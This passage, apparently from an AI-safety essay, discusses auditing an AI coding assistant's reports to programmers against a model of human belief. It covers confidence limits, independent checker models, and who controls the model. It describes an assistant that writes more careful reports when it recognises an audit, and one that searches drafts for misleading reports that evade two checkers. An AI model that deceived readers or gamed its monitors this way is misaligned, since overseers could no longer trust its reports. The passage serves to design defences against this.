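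The confidence level matters when people quote such results. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening probably fails less than once per million miles. By the same arithmetic, the test supports that rate with only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about three million miles without an intervention. They add that the result may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. Programmers who get used to an assistant may likewise read its reports less carefully.

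The 1% limit applies only to the population and reports the auditor sampled. If 5% of users are beginners, the audit would include about 15 of them, and finding no failures among 15 people would only support a limit of about 18%. If all 300 participants had read the same report, the result would cover only that report. The auditor can also test *M* by comparing its predictions with what participants say they believe. But each participant reads only one report, so a good match doesn't show that she is within *d* of *M* for the other reports. People also tend to report credences too close to 0.5, which could hide some failures.

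An assistant that recognises an audit could also write more careful reports for the participants. The auditor could reduce this risk by recruiting programmers in advance but choosing which of their sessions to examine only after the assistant has sent its reports. The auditor would then ask each programmer how likely the module is to work, and run the full set of tests afterwards. The assistant might know that audits happen, but it couldn't tell which reports the auditor would choose.

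Results also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and switching to a backup if observations contradict the world model. A car's sensors supply such observations constantly, but nothing similar records a programmer's beliefs, so the developer would have to keep asking some users what they believe.

After such an audit, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that a named version of the assistant, in reports to professional programmers about broken modules over a given three months, left no more than about 1% of them above 0.6. This is much weaker than a promise that the assistant never deceives anyone, but outsiders could check it.

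### Using several models

A developer could require every report to pass two human models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safety components each fail at most once in *n* cases and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in *n*² cases. With independent failures, two human models that each miss one misleading report in 100 would both miss one in 10,000. But if the second model misses half the reports the first misses, both miss one in 200.

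The difference grows when the assistant searches through many drafts. If it tries 1,000 misleading ones, the chance that at least one passes both models is about 10% when the models' errors are independent and over 99% when the models share half their errors.

Two language models trained on similar text would probably share many errors. A model fitted to experiments with readers and one based on explicit rules might share fewer, but the developer would have to test both on the same people to find out. Good average predictions aren't enough to justify relying on a model either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy doesn't establish that it is safe to rely on.

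### Who should control the human model

Whoever chooses *M* decides which reports pass. A developer has reason to choose a model of wary readers, because the check will then allow more reassuring reports. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to state their assumptions, as developers in other safety-critical industries must, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs, so people will need to examine those specifications and assumptions carefully. She also asks how the people affected by a specification can have a legitimate say in it.

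The model would also need updating as readers learn what phrases like "all the tests I ran" can be used to hide. Each update could change which reports pass, so a certificate should name the version of *M* it relies on. A separate body could test each version on people and keep their answers from the developer, who might otherwise train the assistant to do well on the same cases.

An accurate public model of how people form beliefs could also help someone manipulate them. A fraudster could use it to find the most misleading messages. The model might help little if testing messages on real people is already cheap, or if AI systems can persuade people without knowing much about them. It would help more if it predicted individuals well, because the fraudster could then tailor each message without a trial that might alert the victim.

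Keeping the model secret would make this harder but would also stop outsiders from challenging its assumptions. The developer could publish the test results and let approved auditors query the model under supervision. Ammann also mentions cryptographic proofs that others can check without seeing confidential information. Such a proof could show that every report had passed *M*, but auditors would still have to compare *M*'s predictions with what real readers believe.
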